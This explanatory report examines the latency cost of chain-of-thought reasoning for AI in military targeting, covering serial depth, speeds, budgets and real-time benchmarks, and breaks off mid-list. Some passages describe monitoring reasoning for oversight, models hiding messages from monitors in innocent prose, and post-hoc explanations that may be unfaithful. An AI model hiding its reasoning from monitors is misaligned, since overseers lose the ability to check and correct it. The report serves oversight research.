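# The time cost of written reasoning in time-critical military AI

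## What written reasoning is and why it takes time

A large language model is a program that takes in text and replies with text. It processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and produces them one at a time. Developers now train most leading models to write out their reasoning before they answer. In this written reasoning, also called a chain of thought, the model sets out the facts, tries a line of argument and often corrects it.

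Armed forces are bringing language models into planning and targeting, where time can be short. A military buyer can impose a reasoning requirement, which is a rule or contract term that the model must write out its reasoning before it answers or acts. Writing out the reasoning adds to the latency, which is the time from a request to the finished answer. The time available runs from learning of an event to the last moment at which a response is still useful. If the latency is longer than the time available, even a good answer arrives too late to be useful.

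A buyer might want written reasoning so that people and software can check a model's recommendations. Suppose a model recommends a strike on a parked truck. An officer who sees only the recommendation can do little except trust or refuse it. An officer who can also read the reasoning may notice that the model identified the truck as a missile launcher from a single image taken the previous day, and can ask for a newer one. A lawyer can look for any mention of the houses nearby. Software can read every chain of reasoning and raise an alarm when one departs from orders, and an inquiry has a record to start from if the strike goes wrong. These checks depend on monitorability, which is how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as cheating, from what the observer can see of the model. Longer reasoning tends to be easier to monitor but takes more time to write, so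 better oversight can mean slower decisions.

A buyer who wants less delay can set a reasoning budget, which is the maximum number of tokens a model may use for reasoning before it must answer. Commercial services usually offer a looser version of this control, as a choice of "effort" levels. When the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its standard tests on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at five effort levels, the model's output ranged from 13.1 million to 143.7 million tokens, and its index score ranged from 58 to 66.

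A buyer can also use a decision model, which writes no text and returns a probability for each listed option in one pass. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten decision models. Each request describes a situation and asks questions that are answered with yes or no, a choice among up to 255 options, or a rating on a scale of up to ten levels. Typical response times ranged from about 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. In one example, the model Jev graded a software vulnerability, giving severity level 4 a probability of 0.76 and level 3 a probability of 0.19. These probabilities show an overseer how confident the model is, but not why. Buyers cannot always choose to go without text, since Chen and colleagues could not switch reasoning off in five of their thirty models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

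### Why the tokens come in series

A model produces each token by running its input through a stack of layers, an operation called a forward pass. The pass gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one token and appends it to the text. The next pass includes that token in its input, so the pass that produces token 501 cannot finish before token 500 exists.

Many chips can share the arithmetic within a single pass. A model can also process a prompt's tokens in parallel, because they all exist from the start, so it can read a ten-page report much faster than it can write one. Extra chips can therefore shorten each pass, up to a point, and serve more requests at once, but they cannot generate the tokens of a single chain in parallel. A system can run ten 200-token chains on the same question and take a vote, but none of those chains can build on the others' work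 the way the later part of a 2,000-token chain builds on the earlier part.

Two methods shorten this series of steps. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, keeping those it accepts. Text diffusion models produce a whole block of tokens in parallel and revise it over several rounds. Both still take some steps in sequence, because each check or revision needs the result of the one before.

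### Opaque serial depth

A model can do the same work silently, without writing it out, when the problem is short. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives a formal argument that a transformer, the standard model design, cannot do this for long problems.

They treat a neural network as a circuit, a diagram of simple operations joined by wires that never loop back. Each operation takes one number or two: it adds, multiplies, picks the larger, or applies a simple curve. The depth of the circuit is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. Depth is thus a measure of unavoidable waiting, since with enough processors everything off that path could run at the same time. Many circuits can compute the same function *f*, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the shallowest one of tolerable size:

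Depth(*f*) = the minimum, over circuits whose size is polynomial in *S*, of the longest path in the circuit

Here *S* is the number of parameters in the network. The size limit rules out a huge table that lists the right output for every possible input and so needs hardly any depth.

The next step is to mark the points in the computation that a person can read. In an ordinary language model, these are the tokens in the prompt and the tokens the model writes. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between readable points, meaning the longest run of sequential computation the model can carry out without writing anything down.

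The worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (one step) and applies a cut-off that turns negative numbers into zero (one step). Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by their weights (one step, because the four multiplications can run at the same time), adds the four products in pairs (two steps) and applies the cut-off (one step). The output needs one step of multiplication and two of addition. The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps.

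Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied the same method by hand to Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. They calculated depths ranging from 4,490 for the smallest version they examined to 11,662 for the largest. The formula for the largest is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T*, where *T* is the length of the text in tokens, so doubling the text adds only 20 steps. These depths are upper bounds. The true depths may be lower, but finding the shallowest possible circuit is generally intractable.

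A model that writes a chain of 2,000 tokens runs 2,000 passes in sequence. If each pass has a depth of up to about 11,500 steps, the model can perform at most about 23 million serial steps. Nearly all of that extra depth is available only through the tokens, so when a task needs more serial steps than one pass can hold, the model must write some of its intermediate results into the text. Complexity theory suggests that such tasks exist. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve some problems that an ordinary step-by-step program solves in reasonable time. One of these problems is planning a sequence of moves whose outcomes depend partly on chance, which resembles much military planning.

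This argument gives no assurance about tasks that fit into one pass, and many tasks may fit, because a pass has eleven thousand steps, each doing a huge number of calculations in parallel. Decision models do all their work in one pass. Some of the most urgent military decisions may well fit into one too, and for those a model could settle on its answer in the first pass and then write two thousand tokens that played no part in it.

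The argument also doesn't show that the text is complete or honest. Some information has to pass through the tokens, but each token records only a fragment of the computation behind it, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that a transformer could in principle hide a second message in innocent-looking prose. But in the stress tests they cite, models that needed their reasoning to do a task struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor. Those results apply to the models tested, and no theorem guarantees that they will hold for later ones.

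*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the research organisation Redwood Research, counts a token as readable if the model first learned its meaning from human text or similar material, even if later training has turned the chain into gibberish. It uses this rule so that a developer can work out a model's depth before training it. A model can therefore have a low depth and an illegible chain.

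Their survey supports the premise of the original argument for most of today's models, since no open model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000. But the premise depends on how models are designed, which can change. A looped model sends its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes a token, which multiplies the depth by the number of loops. A latent-reasoning model feeds its internal state back in place of tokens, and 2,000 such steps would give it the serial depth of a long written chain of thought without producing any text. GPT-6 Astra is already markedly less monitorable than OpenAI's earlier models. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed but call the cause unclear, and OpenAI's chief scientist has put Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

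### Adding up the delay

For a model that does write its reasoning, the delay follows from a short sum:

latency = waiting and reading time + (reasoning tokens ÷ tokens per second) + answer time

Waiting time is the delay from the network and any queue, and reading time is how long the model takes to process the prompt. Answer time is the length of the answer divided by the same writing speed.

Writing 2,000 tokens of reasoning, or roughly 1,500 words of English, takes 20 seconds at 100 tokens per second and 2 seconds at 1,000 tokens per second. With one second added for waiting and reading, plus the time to write a 50-token answer, the totals are 21.5 seconds and 3.05 seconds. Writing ten times faster therefore cuts the total delay only about sevenfold, and about a third of the delay on the faster machine comes from steps other than reasoning.

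A buyer would set a reasoning budget by doing the same calculation in reverse, starting from the time available. With 10 seconds and the other terms unchanged, the slow machine has time for 850 tokens of reasoning and the fast one 8,950.

Actual speeds differ by a factor of twenty or more. Artificial Analysis, in *Comparison of Models*, divides a request's output tokens by the total request time, so its speeds already include some waiting. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and has since replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra. For the earlier model, Artificial Analysis, in *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 45 to 49 tokens per second depending on the effort level. The delay before the first token of the answer varied far more, from 3.1 seconds at low effort to 5.9 at medium, 36.7 at high, 96.5 at the next level and 200.4 at the maximum. At 45 tokens per second, 200 seconds corresponds to about 9,000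 tokens. These delays add up on work that takes many requests in a row, and a typical task in the firm's index took GPT-6 Astra 3.1 minutes at low effort and 19.2 minutes at the maximum.

These figures vary from one measurement to the next. On another occasion Artificial Analysis recorded 39 tokens per second and a wait of 267 seconds for Astra at maximum effort, and on yet another it recorded 54 tokens per second. A planner who needs an answer within a fixed time should look at the slow readings.

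Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 write at similar speeds on their standard service. The speed for Fable 5.1 comes from Artificial Analysis, and the speed for Opus 5 comes from the newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Opus 5 also has a fast mode that runs at about two and a half times the standard speed and costs more. The open-weight GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run, is about twice as fast as Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2*.

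Special hardware can make models generate text faster. OpenAI's *Ultrafast mode preview* advertises GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 14 times its standard speed on Cerebras chips, so far only for selected customers. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, gives up to eight times the standard speed for Astra on Nvidia's chips, which would be between 360 and 390 tokens per second from the measured base. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* reports a test on a rack of 72 Nvidia processors, where a single session had reached 596 tokens per second about a month earlier.

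All of that equipment sits in data centres. The nearest thing to command-post hardware is a standard server with eight graphics processors. Gizchina's *Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro Just Hit 1,000 Tokens Per Second!* (2026), a trade-press account of Xiaomi's own result, reports that a trillion-parameter model passed 1,000 tokens per second on one such server. A headquarters with a generator and adequate cooling could house it.

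| Model and setting | Tokens per second | Time for 2,000 tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard service | 45–49 | 41–44 s | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Opus 5, standard service | 52.8 | 38 s | *Claude Debuts Another Opus* |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort | 69 | 29 s | Artificial Analysis |
| GLM-5.2, reasoning switched off | 141 | 14 s | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 2.7 s | OpenAI |
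| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one session on a 72-processor rack | 848 | 2.4 s | EconoTimes |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro, one eight-processor server | over 1,000 | under 2 s | Gizchina |

A computer that fits in a vehicle will be slower, and its memory speed sets a rough upper limit. To write each token, the processor has to read from memory the weights the model uses, which are numbers set during training. If the memory delivers 250 gigabytes per second and those weights take up 10 gigabytes, the computer can write at most 25 tokens per second without techniques like speculative decoding, so 2,000 tokens take at least 80 seconds. A model a fifth of that size could reach 125 tokens per second, but it would probably reason less well. The crew could instead send the request to a distant data centre, but they would then depend on a radio link that an enemy may jam.

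### Latency and throughput

The calculations so far cover one decision at a time. A headquarters under attack faces many, so the relevant measure there is throughput, the number of decisions a system completes in a given time. A system can complete a single decision quickly and still have low throughput, or the reverse. The 848 tokens per second in the DeepSeek test is the speed of a single session, and EconoTimes notes that it does not measure the rack's combined output.

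Little's law connects the two. The operations researcher John Little proved it in 1961, and it holds for the long-run averages of any stable queue:

decisions in progress = arrival rate × time per decision

Suppose five new radar tracks arrive each second and each requires a decision. If a decision takes 20 seconds, the system has 100 reasoning chains in progress at any moment. At 2 seconds it has ten, and with a decision model that takes 0.2 seconds it has one. If the hardware can hold only 40 chains at once and each takes 20 seconds, the system completes two decisions a second while five tracks arrive, so the backlog grows by three every second for as long as the raid lasts. The waiting term in the latency formula then keeps growing and becomes much larger than the other terms.

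Adding hardware fixes this shortage but not the slowness of a single chain. Operators can also ease the shortage more cheaply by processing many requests together in a batch. The slow part of producing a token is fetching the weights from memory, and once the processor has fetched them, it can use them for every chain in the batch. But each chain also needs its own arithmetic and its own stored record of earlier tokens, which the processor must fetch separately. Each round of tokens therefore takes longer as the batch grows, which slows every chain in it.

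Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that each decision takes 2,000 tokens. A machine running 20 chains in a batch at 100 tokens per second each writes 2,000 tokens per second in total. It completes one decision every second, and each decision takes 20 seconds. With 100 chains at 40 tokens per second each, it writes 4,000 tokens per second and completes two decisions every second, but each decision takes 50 seconds. An operator who pays for the hardware will like the larger batch, but a battery commander with 30 seconds to respond cannot use it. A military buyer therefore learns very little from a supplier's figure for decisions per hour unless the supplier also gives the latency under the same load.

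### Before the action, beside it and after it

Everything above assumes that the model writes its reasoning before the action is taken. A reasoning requirement calls for this order, and it is the only one that lets someone stop the action because of what the text says. If a person does the checking, the latency formula leaves out the largest term, which is reading time. At 250 words a minute, 1,500 words take six minutes to read, so it hardly matters whether the model wrote them in 20 seconds or in two. Software can read much faster, so in urgent work the check before the action will mostly be done by another program, or by a person glancing at a summary.

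A system can also produce written reasoning while it acts, so that the reasoning doesn't delay the action. A decision model picks an option at once and the response begins, while a slower model works through the same facts in writing and raises an alarm if it reaches a different conclusion. The alarm is useful when the response takes long enough for a crew to call it off, and much less useful when the response is over in a second. The text explains the slower model's conclusion, but not why the decision model chose as it did.

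Reasoning written after an action does not delay it, although it still uses computing power. It can be logged, and an investigator can check its claims against sensor data. But the argument from serial depth does not apply to it, because the model had already made the decision without the text. The explanation may be accurate or merely plausible, and a reader cannot tell which from the text alone.

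## Which decisions a model gets right without written reasoning

Written reasoning barely improves the answer on some decisions. To find out which, Chen and colleagues sorted 92,125 questions from 268 public sources into 105 tasks. They added 138 interactive environments, such as web shops, games and driving simulators, and ran seven closed and thirteen open language models alongside the ten decision models.

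None of the tasks is military. The closest are spotting an intrusion in network traffic and sorting emergency patients by urgency. Many of the sources for the tasks have been public for years, so the models may have been trained on some of the answers. Chen and colleagues warn that a high score does not make a model fit for decisions where errors can harm people. The results are a better guide to which kinds of decision need written reasoning than to how accurate a model would be in a command post.

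### How a request works

Each request describes a situation in a few named text fields, such as a message or a log entry. Each question about the situation has its own instructions and a description of each option. For example, one request contains the date 18 March 1968, and the question is which of four listed dates falls 80 days later.

All the models get the same request and must return a probability for each option. Decision models do this directly. Closed models write the probabilities as numbers, which takes a few dozen tokens even with reasoning switched off. For open models, Chen and colleagues measured the probability that the model's next token would be each option's label. That takes one pass and produces no text, so an ordinary open model can serve as a decision model.

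Accuracy is the share of questions on which the most probable option is the right one. The Brier score measures the quality of the probabilities themselves:

Brier score = the sum, over all options, of (*p* − *t*)²

Here *p* is the probability the model gave an option, and *t* is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The score runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Suppose a model gives a radar track a probability of 0.7 of being hostile and 0.3 of being friendly. If the track is hostile, the score is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. If it is friendly, the score is 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98. If the model had given hostile a probability of 0.99 and been wrong, it would have scored 1.96.

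Probabilities matter because an operator may want to set a threshold, for example letting the system act alone above 0.95 and calling an officer below it. This rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. If the answers a model gives at 0.95 are right only three times in four, the system will refer far too few doubtful answers to the officer.

### Accuracy and delay side by side

These are the results for six of the models on the 78,362 questions that ask for a judgment on a fixed input:

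| Model and setting | Accuracy | Brier score | Typical latency | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, lowest effort | 81.1% | 0.232 | 2.3 s | 132 |
| Grok 4.7, lowest effort | 77.5% | 0.306 | 6.7 s | 765 |
| GPT-6 Sol, reasoning off | 77.4% | 0.340 | 1.4 s | 37 |
| Gemma-4-31B, reasoning off | 73.9% | 0.474 | 0.06 s | 0 |
| Jev (decision model) | 72.6% | 0.349 | 0.32 s | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, lowest effort | 71.8% | 0.534 | 0.28 s | 95 |

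Claude Opus 5.5 gets 19 questions in 100 wrong, while Jev gets 27 wrong but takes about a seventh of the time. Reasoning shouldn't get all the credit for the difference in accuracy, because Opus 5.5 is probably stronger in other ways too. GPT-6 Sol with reasoning off is almost as accurate as Grok 4.7, which writes 765 tokens and takes more than four times as long.

The latencies of the hosted and self-run models are not directly comparable. Chen and colleagues reached Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7, GPT-6 Sol and Jev over the internet, so those times include the network and the provider's own overhead. They ran Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-120b on their own data-centre processors, one request at a time on an idle server. Hosted models are also less repeatable. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) reports that a second run of Jev, five days after the first, matched it on 96.3% of 2,783 decisions.

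The gpt-oss-120b result matters most for the argument about speed, because its reasoning cannot be switched off. At its lowest effort, the model wrote 95 tokens (about 70 words) in 0.28 seconds, a rate of at least 330 tokens per second. A short chain of reasoning on local data-centre hardware therefore takes no longer than a call to a hosted decision model that writes nothing. If a decision allows a few seconds, a supplier with such hardware cannot claim that written reasoning is inherently too slow.

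It is less clear whether those 95 tokens were useful. Gemma-4-31B was more accurate without any reasoning tokens, and nearly five times as fast. Since gpt-oss-120b cannot run without reasoning, the test cannot show how much its reasoning helped. The 0.28 seconds would also grow on a busy server, as Little's law implies.

### Which decisions lose most

The gap in accuracy between decision models and the best reasoning models depends heavily on the kind of question. The next table shows accuracy in six of the benchmark's thirteen domains. The first column of figures is for the best decision model in each domain.

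| Domain | Best decision model | GPT-6 Sol, reasoning off | Claude Opus 5.5, lowest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 48.3% | 53.3% | 61.6% |
| Computer code | 68.9% | 74.2% | 82.0% |
| Tables and logs | 83.0% | 87.9% | 95.2% |
| Retrieval and matching | 77.0% | 77.6% | 78.8% |
| Filtering, grouping and ranking | 77.1% | 74.9% | 77.7% |
| Safety and moderation | 86.7% | 90.7% | 86.2% |

Forecasting loses the most accuracy without written reasoning, 13.3 points. In one forecasting task, the model must predict which of three energy commodities will rise most in price over 90 days. Even with reasoning, the best model gets nearly four in ten forecasting questions wrong. Retrieval, filtering and grouping lose almost no accuracy. Deciding whether two reports describe the same vehicle is closer to matching, and predicting whether a column will cross a river tonight is closer to forecasting,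 though nobody has tested either with and without written reasoning.

Comparing a model with itself gives cleaner evidence. *SO-Arena* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, StartLux Auto, with reasoning always on and then always off. Its accuracy in mathematics was 92.5% with reasoning and 50.8% without. Reasoning added little on general knowledge, emotion in text and retrieval. The paper also compared a larger decision model, GLiDE, with GPT-6 Luna reasoning at medium effort. GLiDE came within four points of Luna on safety questions, tool use and checking whether a task was complete. Reasoning helps most when the model has to derive the answer in steps and least when the answer is more or less visible in the evidence, which fits the argument from serial depth.

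Models do poorly on some questions with or without written reasoning. *S1Arena-MM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to images, video and sound. On yes-or-no questions about physical outcomes, such as whether two objects will touch or a car is about to crash, none of 33 models scored above 61%, where guessing gives 50%. With reasoning switched on, no model scored above 58%. Requiring written reasoning on such questions would add delay without improving accuracy.

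Decision models can also choose only from the listed options. If the list offers a tank, a launcher and a supply truck, the probabilities must add up to 1 across those three even when the vehicle is an ambulance. To test whether the models could detect this problem, Li and colleagues removed the correct option from questions and measured how well each model's estimates separated the altered questions from the intact ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the decision models scored from close to 0 to about 0.8, and their general accuracy predicted these scores poorly. A model that reasons in writing can at least write that none of the options fits, but Li and colleagues did not run this test on the reasoning models, so how often they would do so is unknown.

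Long sequences of actions are much harder than single choices. In Chen and colleagues' recorded tasks, the ordinary open model Qwen3.5-9B, the decision model Decision-2.0-Vega-27B and Jev each chose the right next step 67.8% of the time. When the models had to carry tasks through from start to finish, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 5.7% of them, Jev in 17.4% and Decision-2.0-Vega-27B in 26.5%. A likely reason is that each error changes the situation for every later choice. If no error could be undone, a model that is right 67.8% of the time would complete ten steps in a row only about 2% of the time. Gemma-4-31B, the best model in these tests, succeeded in 32.9% of tasks without writing any reasoning.

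Reasoning can help a great deal here, but training can provide some of the same benefit. In a set of games that Lin and colleagues used, Qwen3.8-27B made 8.1% of the possible progress without reasoning and 28.0% with it, using an average of 1,636 tokens per decision. Three decision models built from the same model made between 22.0% and 33.3% without writing anything. The games did not advance until the model moved, so the delay from reasoning did not lower its score.

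### What happens when the reasoning budget is too small

A buyer could try to save time by keeping the reasoning requirement but limiting the reasoning to a small number of tokens. Chen and colleagues tested this on four open models. They let each model write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning per question, cut the text at various points, marked the reasoning as finished and recorded the answer. They did not tell the models about the limit.

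When reasoning was capped at 128 tokens, some models did worse than with no reasoning. DiffusionGemma fell from 69.7% to 56.3%, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B lost 4.6 points. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, all four models improved, and Qwen3.8-27B rose from 70.2% to 75.6%. Lin and colleagues also found that a 128-token cap lowered DiffusionGemma's score on images and video by more than 13 points.

The loss seems to come from the interruption more than from anything in the text. When Chen and colleagues put DiffusionGemma in reasoning mode and gave it an empty chain, it lost 13.5 points, as much as it did with 128 tokens. A model in this mode tends to keep reasoning where the answer should come.

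A token limit can greatly reduce a model's accuracy on school mathematics when it reasons in writing. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-8B on 1,319 problems, with a limit of 512 tokens for reasoning and answer together. It solved 93.1% in its ordinary mode and 56.9% in its reasoning mode. About 37% of the reasoning chains ended within the limit, and 99% of those gave the right answer, compared with 31.8% of the chains that hit the limit. A larger model with 27 billion parameters solved only 18.4% in reasoning mode, because it wrote longer chains and almost none of them finished.

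However, the model presumably wrote out some reasoning in the ordinary mode too, since it averaged 152 tokens per problem, far more than a bare number needs. Evidently, a short, complete chain of reasoning can do well where a long one cut off partway fails.

Reasoning that is cut off early is not always worse than no reasoning. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) stopped seven reasoning models at different points on five sets of multiple-choice exam questions. They then either made the same model answer or gave Jev the question and the last part of the unfinished text. If a model had already finished, they kept its answer.

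| Reasoning budget (tokens) | Same model answers | Jev answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.4% | 68.0% |
| 500 | 65.5% | 73.9% |
| 1,500 | 71.7% | 75.8% |
| 4,000 | 75.0% | 76.5% |
| 16,000 | 76.8% | 77.0% |

These models gained 12 points from their first 500 tokens but were still less accurate than Jev working from the question alone. Most of their improvement came within the first 2,000 tokens. Giving Jev the unfinished text recovers much of the accuracy lost to a low token limit. However, the text then explains the decision less well, because a different model makes the final choice and leaves no record of how it used the text.

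Longer budgets can also make a model overconfident. At 2,048 tokens, Qwen3.8-27B was right 75.6% of the time, but its average confidence in its chosen option had risen from 81.4% to 97.4%. Its Brier score worsened from 0.391 to 0.430 even though it answered more questions correctly. Even if it had been fully confident in every correct answer, its confidence in the wrong ones would have averaged about 89%. An operator who had set a confidence threshold with reasoning off would have to choose a new one with reasoning on. The problem is common. Reasoning worsened the Brier scores of 10 of the 13 models that Lin and colleagues tested on images, and 12 of the 13 on video.

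The wording of a reasoning requirement therefore matters. Suppose a contract requires only that written reasoning be present and that the answer arrive within one second, and the hardware writes 150 tokens per second. A supplier can comply by cutting off every chain of reasoning at about 100 tokens. The buyer then gets about 75 words of reasoning each time, which may end before the point that settled the decision, and the answers may be worse than the same model would have given with no reasoning.

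A better requirement would set a minimum share of reasoning chains that must finish within the budget and make the supplier report accuracy at that budget with reasoning on and off. It could also send any decision whose chain did not finish to an officer or a fallback rule, because those answers were the most likely to be wrong in Nie and colleagues' test.

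## What happens when the world moves while the model reasons

In most of the tests described so far, the question stayed the same however long the model took to answer. But radar tracks change and trucks move while a model reasons. Since 2025, several research groups have built tests in which a game or a market keeps running while the model works on its response, so a sound action can arrive too late to be useful.

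In all of these tests, the software sends the model a description of the game's current state and keeps the game running while the model responds. Until an answer arrives, the software repeats the last action or does nothing. It then applies the answer to whatever state the game has reached. If researchers also run the same game with the clock stopped during each response, they can separate failures caused by poor choices from those caused by delay. The paused score measures the quality of the model's choices, and the drop from the paused score to the live one measures the effect of the delay.

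### Action age

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, distinguish the latency of a response from the age of the action that follows it:

action age = time the action takes effect − time of the observation behind it

The action age includes the latency and any further wait before the action takes effect. In one recorded game of Snake, a left turn was safe when the model observed the board. The model took 824 milliseconds to choose the turn, but the snake moved every 667 milliseconds. By the time the turn took effect, the snake had already moved down a square, and the turn led it into a deadly decoy.

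The difference between latency and action age would be larger in a command post. Suppose a model takes 20 seconds to recommend a strike on a moving truck, an officer takes 15 seconds to approve it and the launcher takes 5 seconds to fire. The latency is 20 seconds and the action age is 40. A contract that limits only the model's latency covers half of those 40 seconds. At 60 kilometres an hour, the truck moves about 670 metres between the observation and the launch, and it keeps moving during the weapon's flight.

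### The same games with the clock stopped and running

Pan and colleagues built RealtimeBench, a benchmark of 180 tasks, with 30 in each of six games. Three of the games are Snake, Tetris and Mario, a platform game. In the other three, the player runs and dodges obstacles (Temple), steers and shoots (River), or times the flaps of a bird's wings (Bird). Every model receives the state as text, with a list of legal actions. The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures the furthest progress towards a fixed target, such as 260 lines in Tetris.

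The main comparison is between OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, which reasoned at medium effort and took about 19 seconds per response, and the decision model Jev, which took about half a second. These are their average scores on ten test tasks per game:

| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, live | Jev, paused | Jev, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.2 | 6.2 | 29.3 | 21.8 |
| Snake | 42.7 | 0.1 | 39.7 | 15.0 |
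| Tetris | 57.1 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 17.7 |
| Temple | 43.9 | 0.6 | 25.7 | 10.9 |
| River | 38.0 | 0.1 | 41.6 | 8.6 |
| Bird | 33.2 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 7.1 |

GPT-6.1-sol won five of the six games with the clock paused, but with the clock running it averaged 1.51, compared with Jev's 13.51. In Snake, GPT-6.1-sol typically took 14 seconds to respond, during which the snake made about 21 moves. Delay also cut Jev's average to about half of what it was with the clock paused. When Pan and colleagues doubled the speed of the games, Jev's average fell to 6.6, while GPT-6.1-sol's was already too low to fall much further.

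Speed alone did not produce good play either. All ten decision models in the test responded in under a second on average, but their live scores ranged from 1.65 to 16.62. The best, StartLux 27B, took twice as long to respond as the worst, Open-Jev-2B. Some responses also took much longer than average. MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed, a language model that Xiaomi promotes for its speed, typically answered in 0.88 seconds in Mario, but one response in twenty took 13.6 seconds or more.

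Newer models have the same problem. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 100 real-time tasks at the highest difficulty. The model passed 8% at low effort and 9% at extra-high effort, because the extra reasoning used up the time in which it might have helped. Slowing the clock helped the higher effort settings more than the lower ones. Pausing the clock raised the pass rate of another model, GPT-6 Luna, from 6.0% to 29.8% across all difficulty levels.

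How much a delay harms performance depends on how fast the situation changes. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini-3.1 Pro on three team tasks, first with the world paused until the model answered and then with the world updating every 40 milliseconds. Its success rate fell from 45% to 40% on a building task and stayed at 55% on a cooking task. In a shooting game, where the model took about three seconds to respond, its success rate fell from 70% to 5%. The first two results are encouraging for military work in which the situation changes slowly, such as planning resupply.

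Those three seconds in the shooting game came from reading the image, writing a short answer and sending data over the network. Wang, Zhao and colleagues had switched off written reasoning in their main tests. In those tests, the share of Gemini's shots that hit a valid target fell from 82% to 23%. On the cooperative level, its score fell from 0.78 to 0.04, while a simple program with hand-written rules scored 0.33 or 0.34 at every speed. So for the fastest tasks, a buyer who drops the reasoning requirement may still get a language model that is too slow, and an ordinary program may do better.

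### One model with and without reasoning

GPT-6.1-sol and Jev differ in much more than whether they reason in writing. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, offer a closer comparison, and their test is also nearer to military work. Two models command equal forces of infantry, archers and cavalry on a map of hexagons, and each sees only part of the enemy's force. Two of the model families in the test came in a "Thinking" version, which reasons at length before acting, and an "Instruct" version, which does not. These are the shares of matches each one won:

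| Model | Turn-based | Real-time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Thinking | 50.0% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Instruct | 23.1% | 72.8% |
| Kimi-K2, Thinking | 100% | 21.0% |
| Kimi-K2, Instruct | 14.3% | 33.7% |

In both families, the reasoning version did better than the other version when the game paused for the model to reason, but worse when the game kept running. The opponents differed between the two modes, so the fair comparison is between versions within a column.

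The number of commands helps to explain the reversal. The Instruct version of Qwen3-30B-A3B issued 492 commands per game, and the Thinking version issued 95. About 31% of the Instruct version's commands failed, compared with 19% of the Thinking version's, but it still issued roughly 340 valid commands per game to the other's 77. It won by acting often, and the failures did little harm because each time a command was rejected, it lost little more than the time needed to send another.

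GLM-4.6 came first in the real-time matches, and Li, Chen and colleagues credit this partly to the highly optimised servers that ran it. Part of the disadvantage of reasoning in real time therefore comes from slow hosting.

### When the slower model wins

In an earlier study, *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that the best balance between speed and quality differs from task to task. They tested Qwen2.5 models as stock traders and as players of the fighting game Street Fighter. They varied the delay by changing the models' size and arithmetic precision, so their results concern speed in general rather than written reasoning.

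The trading test replayed one day's prices for Nvidia and Amazon shares and gave faster traders better prices. A model with 14 billion parameters took 713 milliseconds to decide and earned 26.52% that day. A model half that size decided in 386 milliseconds, but its trades were bad and it lost 7.25%. One day of trading is weak evidence for the exact figures, but the smaller model lost money at every setting that Kang and colleagues list for it.

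In Street Fighter, the best player was a model with 3 billion parameters that responded in 195 milliseconds. A smaller model responded in 142 milliseconds but played worse. The game can carry out only about five actions per second, so responding in less than 200 milliseconds brought no advantage to offset the smaller model's lower quality.

A military task can have a similar floor, for example when a launcher accepts only one command every few seconds. If the situation allows more time than the floor, the extra time can be used for a better model or for written reasoning. Kang and colleagues also found that cutting response time too far can ruin a model. The 14-billion-parameter trader still earned 12.93% at 623 milliseconds, but at 558 milliseconds its output broke down and it earned nothing.

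### Running a fast model and a slow one together

A system can avoid choosing between a quick answer and a long chain of reasoning by running two models at once. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, using their Real-Time Reasoning Gym. Its three games involve crossing a busy road, playing Snake, and cooking with a partner. The gym measures time in tokens so that the results don't depend on hardware. The game advances one step each time the model has written a set number of tokens, from 32,000 in the slowest setting to 4,000 in the fastest.

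Wen and colleagues compared three designs, all built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek:

- The planning agent reasons to the end and then carries out a series of moves. Its average score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 as the time per step shrank, because it was following plans for a situation that had passed.
- The reactive agent uses a model without long reasoning and always answers within the step. Faster clocks did not affect it, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder.
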